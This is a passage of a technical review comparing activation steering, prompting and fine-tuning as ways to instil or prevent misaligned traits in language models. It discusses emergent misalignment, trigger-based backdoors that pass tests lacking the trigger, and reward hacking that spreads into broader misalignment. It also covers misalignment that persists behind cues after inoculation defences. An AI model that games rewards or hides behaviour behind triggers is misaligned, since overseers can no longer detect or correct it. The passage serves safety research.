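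The comparison doesn't include steering vectors either. Since a fixed vector adds the same amount to every prompt, it might well behave more like the evil system prompt than like fine-tuning. Measuring the distance pattern in Nadaf's steered model, with the steering strength set to match the fine-tuned model's average rate, would test this.

### Misalignment from narrow examples

The eight evil examples show the model broad misbehaviour, which it only has to continue, whereas a model fine-tuned on narrow data has to generalise from that data to misbehave broadly. Afonin and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2025 by putting narrow examples in the prompt, and found that these can also make a model broadly misaligned.

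That is evidence that both methods can lead from narrow examples to broad harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is the same. The average scores, 17.5 for Li's evil examples and 27.7 for fine-tuning, don't show this either, because the two methods used different examples. A test would need to give a model the same narrow examples in both ways, adjust the number of examples until the average rates match, and then compare the answers question by question. Comparing the distance pattern would also help, since it can differ even when the averages match.

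### Steering a misaligned model back

Another test of the persona account is whether a vector from the original model can undo the fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) extracted an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B, using 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and a system prompt told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. They then steered the fine-tuned model with the honesty direction.

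They didn't add a fixed vector. For each token, they calculated how far the activation already pointed towards honesty, ρ = h·v, where v is the honesty direction with length 1. If ρ was below a threshold m, the first version of their method moved it to a target value s:

h ← h + (s − ρ)v

Activations above the threshold did not change. The second version instead reflected ρ across the threshold, so the further an activation was below it, the further it moved. Both versions are therefore activation adapters.

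The first version reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% and the second to 20.8%. A direction from the original model can therefore still reduce misalignment after fine-tuning, though about half of it remained. Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning didn't rotate the honesty direction. Their result doesn't establish this, since a partly rotated direction could still have some effect. They could have tested it by comparing the original direction with one extracted from the fine-tuned model.

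MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Fine-tuning had reduced the honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the two versions of steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. Steering had not restored the original model, since the steered model was more honest than the original on MASK but much less aligned on the other test.

Honesty is also different from alignment, since a model can give harmful advice and honestly present it as harmful. In the original Llama model, the first version of the honesty steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 82.2% to 65.8%, because the activations on many ordinary questions fell below the honesty threshold. The second version lowered it only to 78.9%.

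## Which safety-relevant differences do fixed vectors and prompts miss?

Two models can misbehave at the same average rate but on different questions, as the comparisons of emergent misalignment showed. The most extreme case is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A model with a backdoor can pass every test that lacks the trigger, and so can a model whose misalignment appears only when the prompt contains cues from its training data. A constant vector seems unable to produce such behaviour, because it shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not the trigger is present.

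Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a fixed vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose a risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and a safe one if it didn't. They added the vector only at the last token before the answer, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose correctly nearly 100% of the time with either the vector or a LoRA update.

They suggest that the vector works by changing where the last token attends. The attention score for an earlier token j depends on the inner product of its key kⱼ with the last token's query. If a matrix W_Q turns activations into queries, then adding v to the last token's activation raises this inner product by

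(W_Q v)·kⱼ

leaving aside normalisation. The increase differs from token to token because the keys differ. If the trigger's key fits W_Q v, the last token attends strongly to the trigger whenever it is there. If the trigger's value vector also pushes towards risk, the model then picks the risky option.

For example, suppose ten tokens, one of them the trigger, all have an attention score of 0, so each gets 10% of the attention. Raising the trigger's attention score by 4 gives it 86%. Suppose also that full attention to the trigger would add 1 to the risky option's score, and the vector itself subtracts 0.5. Together, these effects contribute +0.36 to the risky option's score with the trigger and −0.5 without it.

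To test this account, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with the base model's. Doing this in every layer stopped the trigger from working, so the vector must act at least partly through attention. But the replacement removes the vector's influence on attention to every token, so it doesn't confirm that the trigger's value vectors push the model towards risk. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

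They also tested whether the models could report that they had a backdoor, which the training examples never mentioned. The vector and LoRA both did worse than the original model, although Betley and colleagues had got better results from fine-tuning. Because LoRA also failed, the experiment does not show whether a vector could replace a fine-tuned model that can report its backdoor.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

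Even without a trigger, one vector can have opposite effects on different inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that the success of steering depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt could make a vector fail.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering vectors are unreliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. The vectors moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

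An average effect does not show this. A vector that adds 2 to the intended answer's score on two thirds of the questions and subtracts 1 on the rest has the same average effect as one that adds 1 on every question.

Braun found that the training activations predict which datasets steering will work poorly on. The steering vector is the average of the activation differences between paired answers. When those differences pointed in directions similar to the average, steering had a stronger effect and moved fewer answers the wrong way. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, but more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, because the differences there largely cancelled out.

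If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, these ratios determine how much the constant vector leaves unexplained. By the earlier formula, variance / (variance + mean²), the unexplained share is 75% at a ratio of two and 94% at a ratio of four.

The other predictor was how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected the activations for wanted and unwanted answers onto the vector and calculated

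d′ = distance between the two means / typical standard deviation

If the means are at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, and the distributions barely overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1, so a shift that suits the average activation is wrong for many individual ones.

Changing the prompts used to compute the vectors didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with instructions or examples. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no format was clearly better than the others, and datasets that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with all of them. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of these behaviours. The tests used one model and forced-choice questions, so the results may not apply to other models or to written answers.

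*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers a reason for the reversals. In some directions, even a small vector changes the output scores a lot, but the change varies erratically with the input. The part of the standard vector that lay along the most sensitive directions, used alone, reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. A vector that helps on average can therefore contain a harmful component, and raising the vector's strength magnifies that component too. The best strength also differs between inputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

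### Predicting which concepts a vector can change

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that needs no training. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix U to the activations at an earlier layer, and checks how often the correct next word already ranks first. Across 24 simple two-answer concepts, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model. For naming continents, logit lens accuracy reached about 70%, and steering raised the target word's probability by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For most concepts involving odd and even numbers, accuracy was below 5% and steering had almost no effect.

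Part of the correlation arises because concepts that the logit lens can't detect usually can't be steered either. Among concepts it detected with more than 10% accuracy, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in three others. Gendered pronouns were an exception, since the logit lens reached 50% accuracy on them but steering raised the probability of "she" by only about 1 percentage point. Billa attributes this to a starting probability of around 40%, though that seems to leave plenty of room for an increase.

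Steering can also fail at layers where concepts are easy to detect. A linear classifier could tell concepts apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. So a researcher who finds a "deception direction" with a classifier can't assume that adding it to the model's activations will make the model deceptive.

Billa's vectors worked best in late layers, where Todd and colleagues' function vectors lost most of their effect. This is probably because Billa's vectors push the model towards one particular word, which needs little further processing, while function vectors select a procedure that later layers still have to carry out. Sycophancy and deception seem closer to procedures than to single words, so the logit lens may be a worse guide to them.

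### Side effects of strong steering

If a vector has too little effect, the obvious remedy is to raise its strength, but this also damages the model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues measure the two effects separately. For each question, they take a matched pair of answers, such as a well-written positive restaurant review and a well-written negative one. Let P₊ be the model's probability of the answer that shows the trait and P₋ its probability of the other. Then

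preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures which answer the model favours, and utility measures how likely it is to give either one. If the model has a 30% chance of writing the positive review and a 10% chance of giving the other answer, the odds are 3 to 1 for preference and 2 to 3 for utility. If stronger steering changes these probabilities to 4% and 0.1%, the preference odds rise to 40 to 1, but the utility odds fall to about 1 to 23 because the model is now less likely to give either answer.

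This measure of utility is crude, since a good review that matches neither reference answer counts against the model.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of three kinds of change to a Gemma and a Qwen model: a steering vector, a LoRA update and ordinary fine-tuning of the down-projection. All three produced similar curves. Preference rose linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. An exaggerated weight change therefore harms a model much as an exaggerated vector does. In practice, though, training sets the strength of a fine-tuned model's weight change, while the experimenter chooses the strength of a difference-of-means vector.

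To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that activations on ordinary text occupy only a small region of activation space. The later layers have learned to process activations from that region, and they become unreliable when steering pushes an activation out of it. A factor D(m), between 0 and 1, represents how well the later layers still work at strength m:

preference = (αm + β) D(m) + b

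utility = β′ D(m) + b′

Preference grows linearly with m while D is close to 1, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. As D approaches zero, preference returns to b, however strong the steering. If b is near zero, this would also explain why very strong steering moved the answers in Bigelow's experiments towards 50:50.

For positive strengths, Xu and colleagues set

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

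with three separate constants for negative ones. The formulas explain more than 95% of the variance in most settings. But the formula for preference has nine adjustable numbers, enough to follow many smooth curves, and a good fit doesn't measure how far the activations have actually moved from their usual region.

The same experiments show how much depends on the way one obtains the vector. The table gives accuracy on the psychopathy questions, in per cent, and an average score from 0 to 2 that combines expressing a concept, following the instruction and writing fluently:

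| | Gemma: psychopathy | Gemma: concepts | Qwen: psychopathy | Qwen: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 100 | 1.45 | 97 | 1.13 |
| LoRA | 100 | 1.52 | 99 | 1.32 |
| Trained vector | 97 | 1.45 | 97 | 1.58 |
| Difference of means | 53 | 1.06 | 55 | 1.00 |

The trained vectors did about as well as the weight changes, while the difference of means barely affected the psychopathy answers. Both the trained vectors and the difference of means are constant, so the weak result here comes from the averaging method. The weight changes were also small, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they hardly explored safety-critical content.

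*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares activation methods with a prompt on two models, counting side effects on language quality, ability, safety and reliability. No activation method achieved more of the intended effect than the prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

Side effects are also hard to guess from the vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering towards each of 67 behaviours changes the others in three models. The cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. It could never explain all of them, because it is symmetric and the effects often aren't. For example, steering towards behaviour A can strengthen B while steering towards B weakens A. The paper reports that a different method can forecast many of the effects before anyone steers the model. If steering a model towards one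 bad behaviour also produces a second, the vector may have caused the second directly, and a model trained to have the first might not show it.

### The same trait in weights and in activations

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, compare the two places directly. Their method, contrastive weight steering, works as follows:

1. Ask a model simple questions under a system prompt that requests a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under one that requests the opposite.
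2. Remove the system prompts. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the first set of answers, giving weights θ₊, and another copy on the second set, giving θ₋. Both runs use LoRA.
3. Subtract one from the other: w = θ₊ − θ₋.
4. Add a multiple of w to the weights of the original model, or of another model fine-tuned from it. A negative multiple suppresses the trait.

Like a difference of means, the subtraction mostly cancels what the two copies share, which here is the format and topics of the training data. The last step is ordinary task arithmetic.

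Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering using persona vectors. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions than the tests in earlier work did. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. For "evilness", activation steering generalized less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. It also produced more contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer when the model reasoned in writing first.

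Another test used a model that had learned never to refuse maths questions. Fierro and Roger tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests, then tested it on harmful questions written in the style of maths problems. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering on the same data didn't. Ordinary training on a mixture of both kinds of data also generalised surprisingly well.

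These results don't establish that changing weights is a better way to instill a trait than changing activations, because the weight vector was also trained by gradient descent, while the persona vector was computed as an average. In Xu's experiments, that difference alone changed a constant vector's score from 97% when trained to 53% when averaged. In an informal replication by a reader of Fierro and Roger's post, weight steering beat a carefully written prompt but did worse than eight activation methods. Fierro and Roger describe their baselines as limited. They tested general ability only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so how much each method reduces it remains largely unknown.

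Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, provide better evidence on that cost. They start from a difference-of-means vector and write it into the weights without any training. Let v be the vector scaled to length 1, and W the output matrix of one attention head or one MLP neuron. The edit is equivalent to

W ← (I + c vvᵀ) W

which adds c v(v·Wh) to the component's output. It magnifies whatever the component already writes along v. The constant c is positive for components that push towards the trait on average, negative for those that push against it, and zero for those that do little either way.

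Sun and colleagues compared this edit with three kinds of activation steering. At equal accuracy on maths, coding and common-sense questions, the edited models beat the strongest steering method by an average of 17.2% on refusing harmful requests and 9.8% on preferring true answers to false ones. One steering method came close to the edit on refusal in a Mistral model, but not on the other traits.

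The edit has the same form as a linear adapter placed directly after W, so adapters on the same components would give exactly the same outputs. The advantage here therefore can't come from storing the change in weights. The fixed vectors lacked a choice of components and an effect that varies with the input.

Weight vectors, unlike fixed activation vectors, can also be used to check fine-tuning runs for emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine similarity between an "evil" weight vector and the weight changes from various fine-tuning runs. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished runs on data that causes emergent misalignment from control runs, without requiring any question that the model answers badly. This method could still miss misalignment unlike the kind that people deliberately wrote into the system prompts.

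### Using a steered model as evidence about a trained one

If a steered model gives a harmful answer, we know that its later layers can produce that answer from the steered activations, but not that any prompt produces those activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces them exactly. A model with a limited context window can read only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in a continuous activation space, and adding a vector to one of these points almost never gives exactly another. The result covers difference-of-means vectors. Even if a vector is chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token, the steered activation almost surely won't match at the next token.

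However, an exact match is a very strict standard. Even a random shift too small to change any answer would fail it, so the distance from a match matters more. Mishra and colleagues examined this in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. At each position, their search tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one that would produce the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

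They then put examples of a steered model's answers in the prompt. With enough examples, the model began to answer similarly, but its activations moved further from the steered model's. This suggests that examples and steering work differently inside the model, even though Bigelow's formula lets one substitute for the other when predicting a yes or no answer. But the distance is an imprecise measure, because a long prompt also changes many activations that don't affect the answer.

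Cao and colleagues' tests showed that how often a steered model misbehaves depends heavily on the steering strength. We therefore can't use its rate of harmful answers to predict a trained model's rate unless something other than the experimenter's preference determines the strength. The same goes for the number of examples in a prompt.

Steering can also mislead about where the behaviour will appear. Fine-tuning on narrow data does most harm on prompts close to the training data, a pattern that evil prompts mostly failed to reproduce. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained an unsafe persona into one block of layers at a time and measured how strongly it spread from one domain to another. The spread weakened, almost without exception, as the trained block moved deeper into the model. Steering the same model at different layers showed no such trend, although the measurements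 were noisy where steering produced few unsafe answers. The fact that steering was most effective at a middle layer therefore reveals little about how far a persona would spread if training changed that layer's weights.

A temporary intervention also doesn't show how long a trained trait would last. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) builds steering into models permanently and then trains them further. Steering towards brevity cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. After further training with human feedback, the steered models' answers still averaged 59.4 tokens, compared with 95.9 for unsteered models that had the same training. Steering weakened more when the new training data opposed it. To find out whether a harmful trait would survive later safety training, researchers have to put the trait into the weights and then do that training.

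## Does supplying a trait during training keep it out of the weights?

Researchers can also steer a model during training, which tests more directly whether a steering vector and a weight change are interchangeable. If the vector already makes the model behave like the training examples, gradient descent needs to change the weights less to produce that behaviour. The behaviour should then disappear when they remove the vector.

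### How much is left to learn

When a single token has two possible answers, fine-tuning minimises the logistic loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the answer in the training data. The gradient of this loss with respect to that answer's log-odds is −(1 − p). The gradient has size 0.9 when the answer's probability is 0.1, and falls to 0.1 if steering raises the probability to 0.9.

A smaller gradient slows learning but doesn't stop it. Suppose a vector raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 by adding 4.4 to z, which takes z from −2.2 to 2.2. If training continues until the steered model gives the answer a probability of 99%, z must reach 4.6, so the weights supply the remaining 2.4. Removing the vector then leaves z at 0.2 and the probability at 55%, compared with 99% if the model had been trained to the same z without steering.

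A strong enough vector can also reverse the gradient. If only a share q of the examples show the trait, the gradient is p − q. With q = 0.8, a vector that raises p to 0.95 makes the trait more common than it is in the data, so training then lowers p. Once p reaches 0.8, removing the vector leaves the trait with a probability of about 2%, below the original 10%.

All this assumes that the effects of the vector and the weights add up.

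### Adding the unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in their 2025 work on persona vectors. To stop a model from becoming evil, they add the evil vector throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, used the method while teaching a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. When they added a hallucination vector at every layer during training, hallucination stayed at its original level and accuracy reached 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model reduced hallucination just as much, but accuracy fell to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while subtracting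 the vector lowered them substantially.

Hallucination was only a side effect in that experiment, since a model can learn true facts without learning to invent things. Preventative steering leaves more of a trait in the model when the training examples themselves show it. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the scores for these traits to between 89% and 100%. Even with the strongest preventative steering they tried, sycophancy remained at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. Their vectors may also have supplied less of the trait because they steered at only one layer.

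MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points in any of their tests, but refusals changed much more. After training on the hallucination data, the smaller Qwen model complied with 72% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Preventative steering reduced this to 4%, although the model still scored 77% for hallucination. The hallucination vector apparently prevented more of the damage to refusals than of the hallucination itself. The sycophancy vector affected refusals less, and the direction of the effect differed between benchmarks.

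Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless data, including answers the model had written itself. Such data give the model almost nothing to learn, yet steering reduced its sycophancy and hallucination from their original levels to about zero. This looks like the reversed gradient, with the weights learning to counteract the vector.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting supplies the trait through text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish, all in capital letters. They put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt of every training example and removed it for testing. On unrelated requests, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. Training with a prompt about capitals instead had the opposite effect.

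The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment from training on three narrow datasets, including insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt about writing code, which didn't mention errors, did not reduce the broad misalignment.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. To test this, they taught a Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". In later training, this sentence limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. A second name, which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well. The effect of a prompt therefore seems to depend at least partly on the behaviour it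 produces.

The most practical use so far is against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning at Anthropic also became misaligned in other settings. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%. The prompt was present both when the model generated its answers and when it trained on them, but not when the researchers tested it. Adding the prompt to finished transcripts and fine-tuning on those did not prevent the misalignment.

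### Do the vector and the prompt do the same thing?

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared the two methods on a Qwen model that they trained on evil answers. They added the evil vector at one layer, or drew one of three evil prompts at random for each example. They matched the strengths by how much each method interfered with learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals:

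| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score (0–100) after training on moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score after training on extremely evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Use of capitals after training on evil data in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Loss on the evil data before training | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Cosine of the training signal with the evil vector | +0.012 | −0.021 | +0.002 |
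| Shift along the evil vector after training | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |

The training signal here is the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations at the start of training. Steering and prompting reduced the evil scores equally well, but they affected the loss and the activations differently.

The prompts lowered the loss, as one would expect if they supplied what the model would otherwise have to learn. The vector raised it. If someone adds εv at every token, the loss changes with the strength ε at the rate

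dL/dε = Σₜ v · ∂L/∂hₜ

The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the gradient along v sums to zero. Beyond that strength, the loss rises and training pushes the activations in the opposite direction to the vector. The loss was lowest at a strength of about 0.75, but stronger vectors protected better. The evil score after training was 63 at strength 1, 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9. At the strengths that work well, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, and training adjusts the weights to compensate.

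This also explains why preventative steering can remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues made a model very evil, then continued the same training with each defence. The model ended 61 points less evil with steering than without a defence, but only 0.7 points less evil with the prompts. Using one fixed prompt instead of three worked somewhat better, but much less well than steering.

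But the gradient's push along the evil vector is only part of the explanation. When Grant and colleagues removed that push while training without a defence, the model still became as evil as before. Removing it during preventative steering raised the final evil score from 24 to 43, so steering still gave some protection. Removing it during inoculation made no difference.

Random vectors and neutral prompts gave almost no protection, so an unusual context alone isn't enough. However, prompts asking for sycophancy, a different trait, sometimes protected against evil, with scores ranging from 12 to 84 depending on the wording.

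Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently compared the methods on narrow bad advice and insecure code in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, and found a larger difference between them. Preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 97% on average, while an inoculation prompt reduced it by about 42%. But steering also suppressed the narrow behaviour. With the medical data, the share of harmful medical answers was 52% both without a defence and with the prompt, compared with 30% with steering.

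In reinforcement learning on harmless maths problems, the order reversed, and the inoculation prompt interfered less with learning than the evil vector did. Training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, with or without the prompt. With the vector at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at 5 it fell to 38%. The logistic argument assumes a fixed correct answer, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find good answers itself, so if the vector spoils its attempts, there is less to reward. The model may also have learned a way of solving problems that works only while the vector is present.

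### Training weights and an adapter together

In preventative steering, the vector is fixed before training starts. Adila and colleagues instead trained a weight update and an activation adapter at the same time, and found that they learned nearly the same directions. Their Proposition 4.2 gives a reason, using a layer that computes

(I + A)(x + (W₂ + ΔW)F(x))

where A is the adapter and ΔW the weight change, both starting near zero. Let the columns of R be the remaining errors on each token, those of Y the layer's original outputs and those of F the hidden vectors. Early in training on squared error,

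A ≈ αRYᵀ and ΔW ≈ αRFᵀ

where α is a small number that grows with time. R comes first in both products, so both changes write along the directions of the remaining errors. If all the errors lie along one direction u, then R = ucᵀ for some vector c. Both updates then write only along u, and whatever error one of them removes is no longer there for the other to learn from.

When there are several error directions, the strongest ones can differ between the two updates because Y and F weight the tokens differently. Adila and colleagues checked for this in a Llama model on Winogrande and found that the 50 strongest directions of the two products almost coincided at the three layers they examined.

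This is why their joint method forces the two updates to write along separate directions. The constraint improved accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but the average gain was only 0.7 percentage points. Without the constraint, joint training did worse than the better of its two components in six of the nine.

The constraint may also prevent some useful combinations of updates. Two updates that write along the same direction can still depend on different inputs, one on the whole residual stream and the other only on the MLP's hidden vector. In the earlier one-axis example of a skip connection, changing x and F(x) by different factors requires both updates to write along that axis.

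### Supplying the trait with a removable weight update

A weight update can also supply the unwanted trait. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Inoculation Adapters*) first train a LoRA update on data that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze it, train a second one on the actual task, and discard the first.

They compared this method with other defences in nine experiments, using models from five families. A frozen update with random weights of the same total size gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave much less protection than one trained on the trait being suppressed. On average, the method suppressed unwanted traits more than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did, but the models also learned less of what they were supposed to learn. These averages are highly uncertain.

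The method has a clearer advantage when no prompt can produce the trait. In one experiment, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that it couldn't use on request. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. The inoculation prompt failed because it couldn't supply an ability the model didn't have. With the frozen update, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word during training.

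### Misalignment behind a cue

The low misalignment scores after these defences were measured mostly on ordinary test questions. Dubiński and colleagues instead tested whether cues from the training data could bring the misalignment back.

They first tried a simpler defence, diluting the bad data. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python strings, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. These answers were about the same broad topics as before, so the cue didn't simply make the models write bad code.

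Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better. The misalignment rate was 0.41% with the cue, still about ten times the rate without it.

Inoculation prompts can become cues for the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

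In another experiment, 90 training examples with a distinctive format gave answers that fit Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers when tested without this prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. But after training with another inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts did so.

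Anthropic's training differs from these experiments in two ways that seem to help. Its models learn from their own answers, and they reason in writing before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both on models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Similar prompts no longer had an effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on answers generated the same way, but with the reasoning deleted, still reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only a small part of the drop.

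### Kept out of the weights, or tied to a context?

A low score without the prompt can't distinguish these possibilities. Let c be 1 when the inoculation prompt is present and 0 when it is absent, and write the log-odds of the trait as

z = a + bc

During training c is always 1, so the examples determine only the sum a + b. Suppose the model shows the trait 10% of the time without the prompt and 90% with it, so that a = −2.2 and b = 4.4. To raise the rate with the prompt to 99%, training has to add 2.4 to the sum. If it adds all of this to a, the model shows the trait 55% of the time without the prompt. If it adds all of this to b, the rate without the prompt stays at 10%, although the sum has risen by the same amount.

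To tell the difference, one has to restore the prompt and compare the trained model with the original under it. In the example, the original model would show the trait 90% of the time and the trained one 99%. Harmless prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt are a more sensitive test, because the original model almost never shows the trait under them. By this test, GPT-4.1 had stored misalignment from the insecure code in its weights and tied it to certain kinds of prompt.

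The corresponding test for preventative steering is to add the vector to both models again, at several strengths. After Grant and colleagues' training, the model's activations had moved away from the evil direction, so it would probably need a stronger vector than the original model to become equally evil. If so, the weights have learned roughly the opposite of the trait. With either defence, however, much of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, so a score measured under a single system prompt can be misleading for both methods.

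A frozen LoRA update may leave fewer cues, because a user can't restore it by typing. Riché and colleagues tested models trained with the basic version of their method on prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords, and found no new cues for misalignment. They also had an AI agent search for harmful prompts by talking to the models, and it found none that worked better than on the original model. They regard the failed search as weak evidence, since there are far more possible prompts than anyone can try. Variants that let the model learn when to weaken the frozen update did leave some cues.

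Misalignment is most likely to remain on prompts close to the training data, and the distance that Li and colleagues measured in the original model's activations could identify those prompts. Another option is to train the model briefly on the unwanted trait again. If it learns the trait much faster than a copy trained only on clean data, it has probably kept part of the trait, even if no prompt has brought it out.
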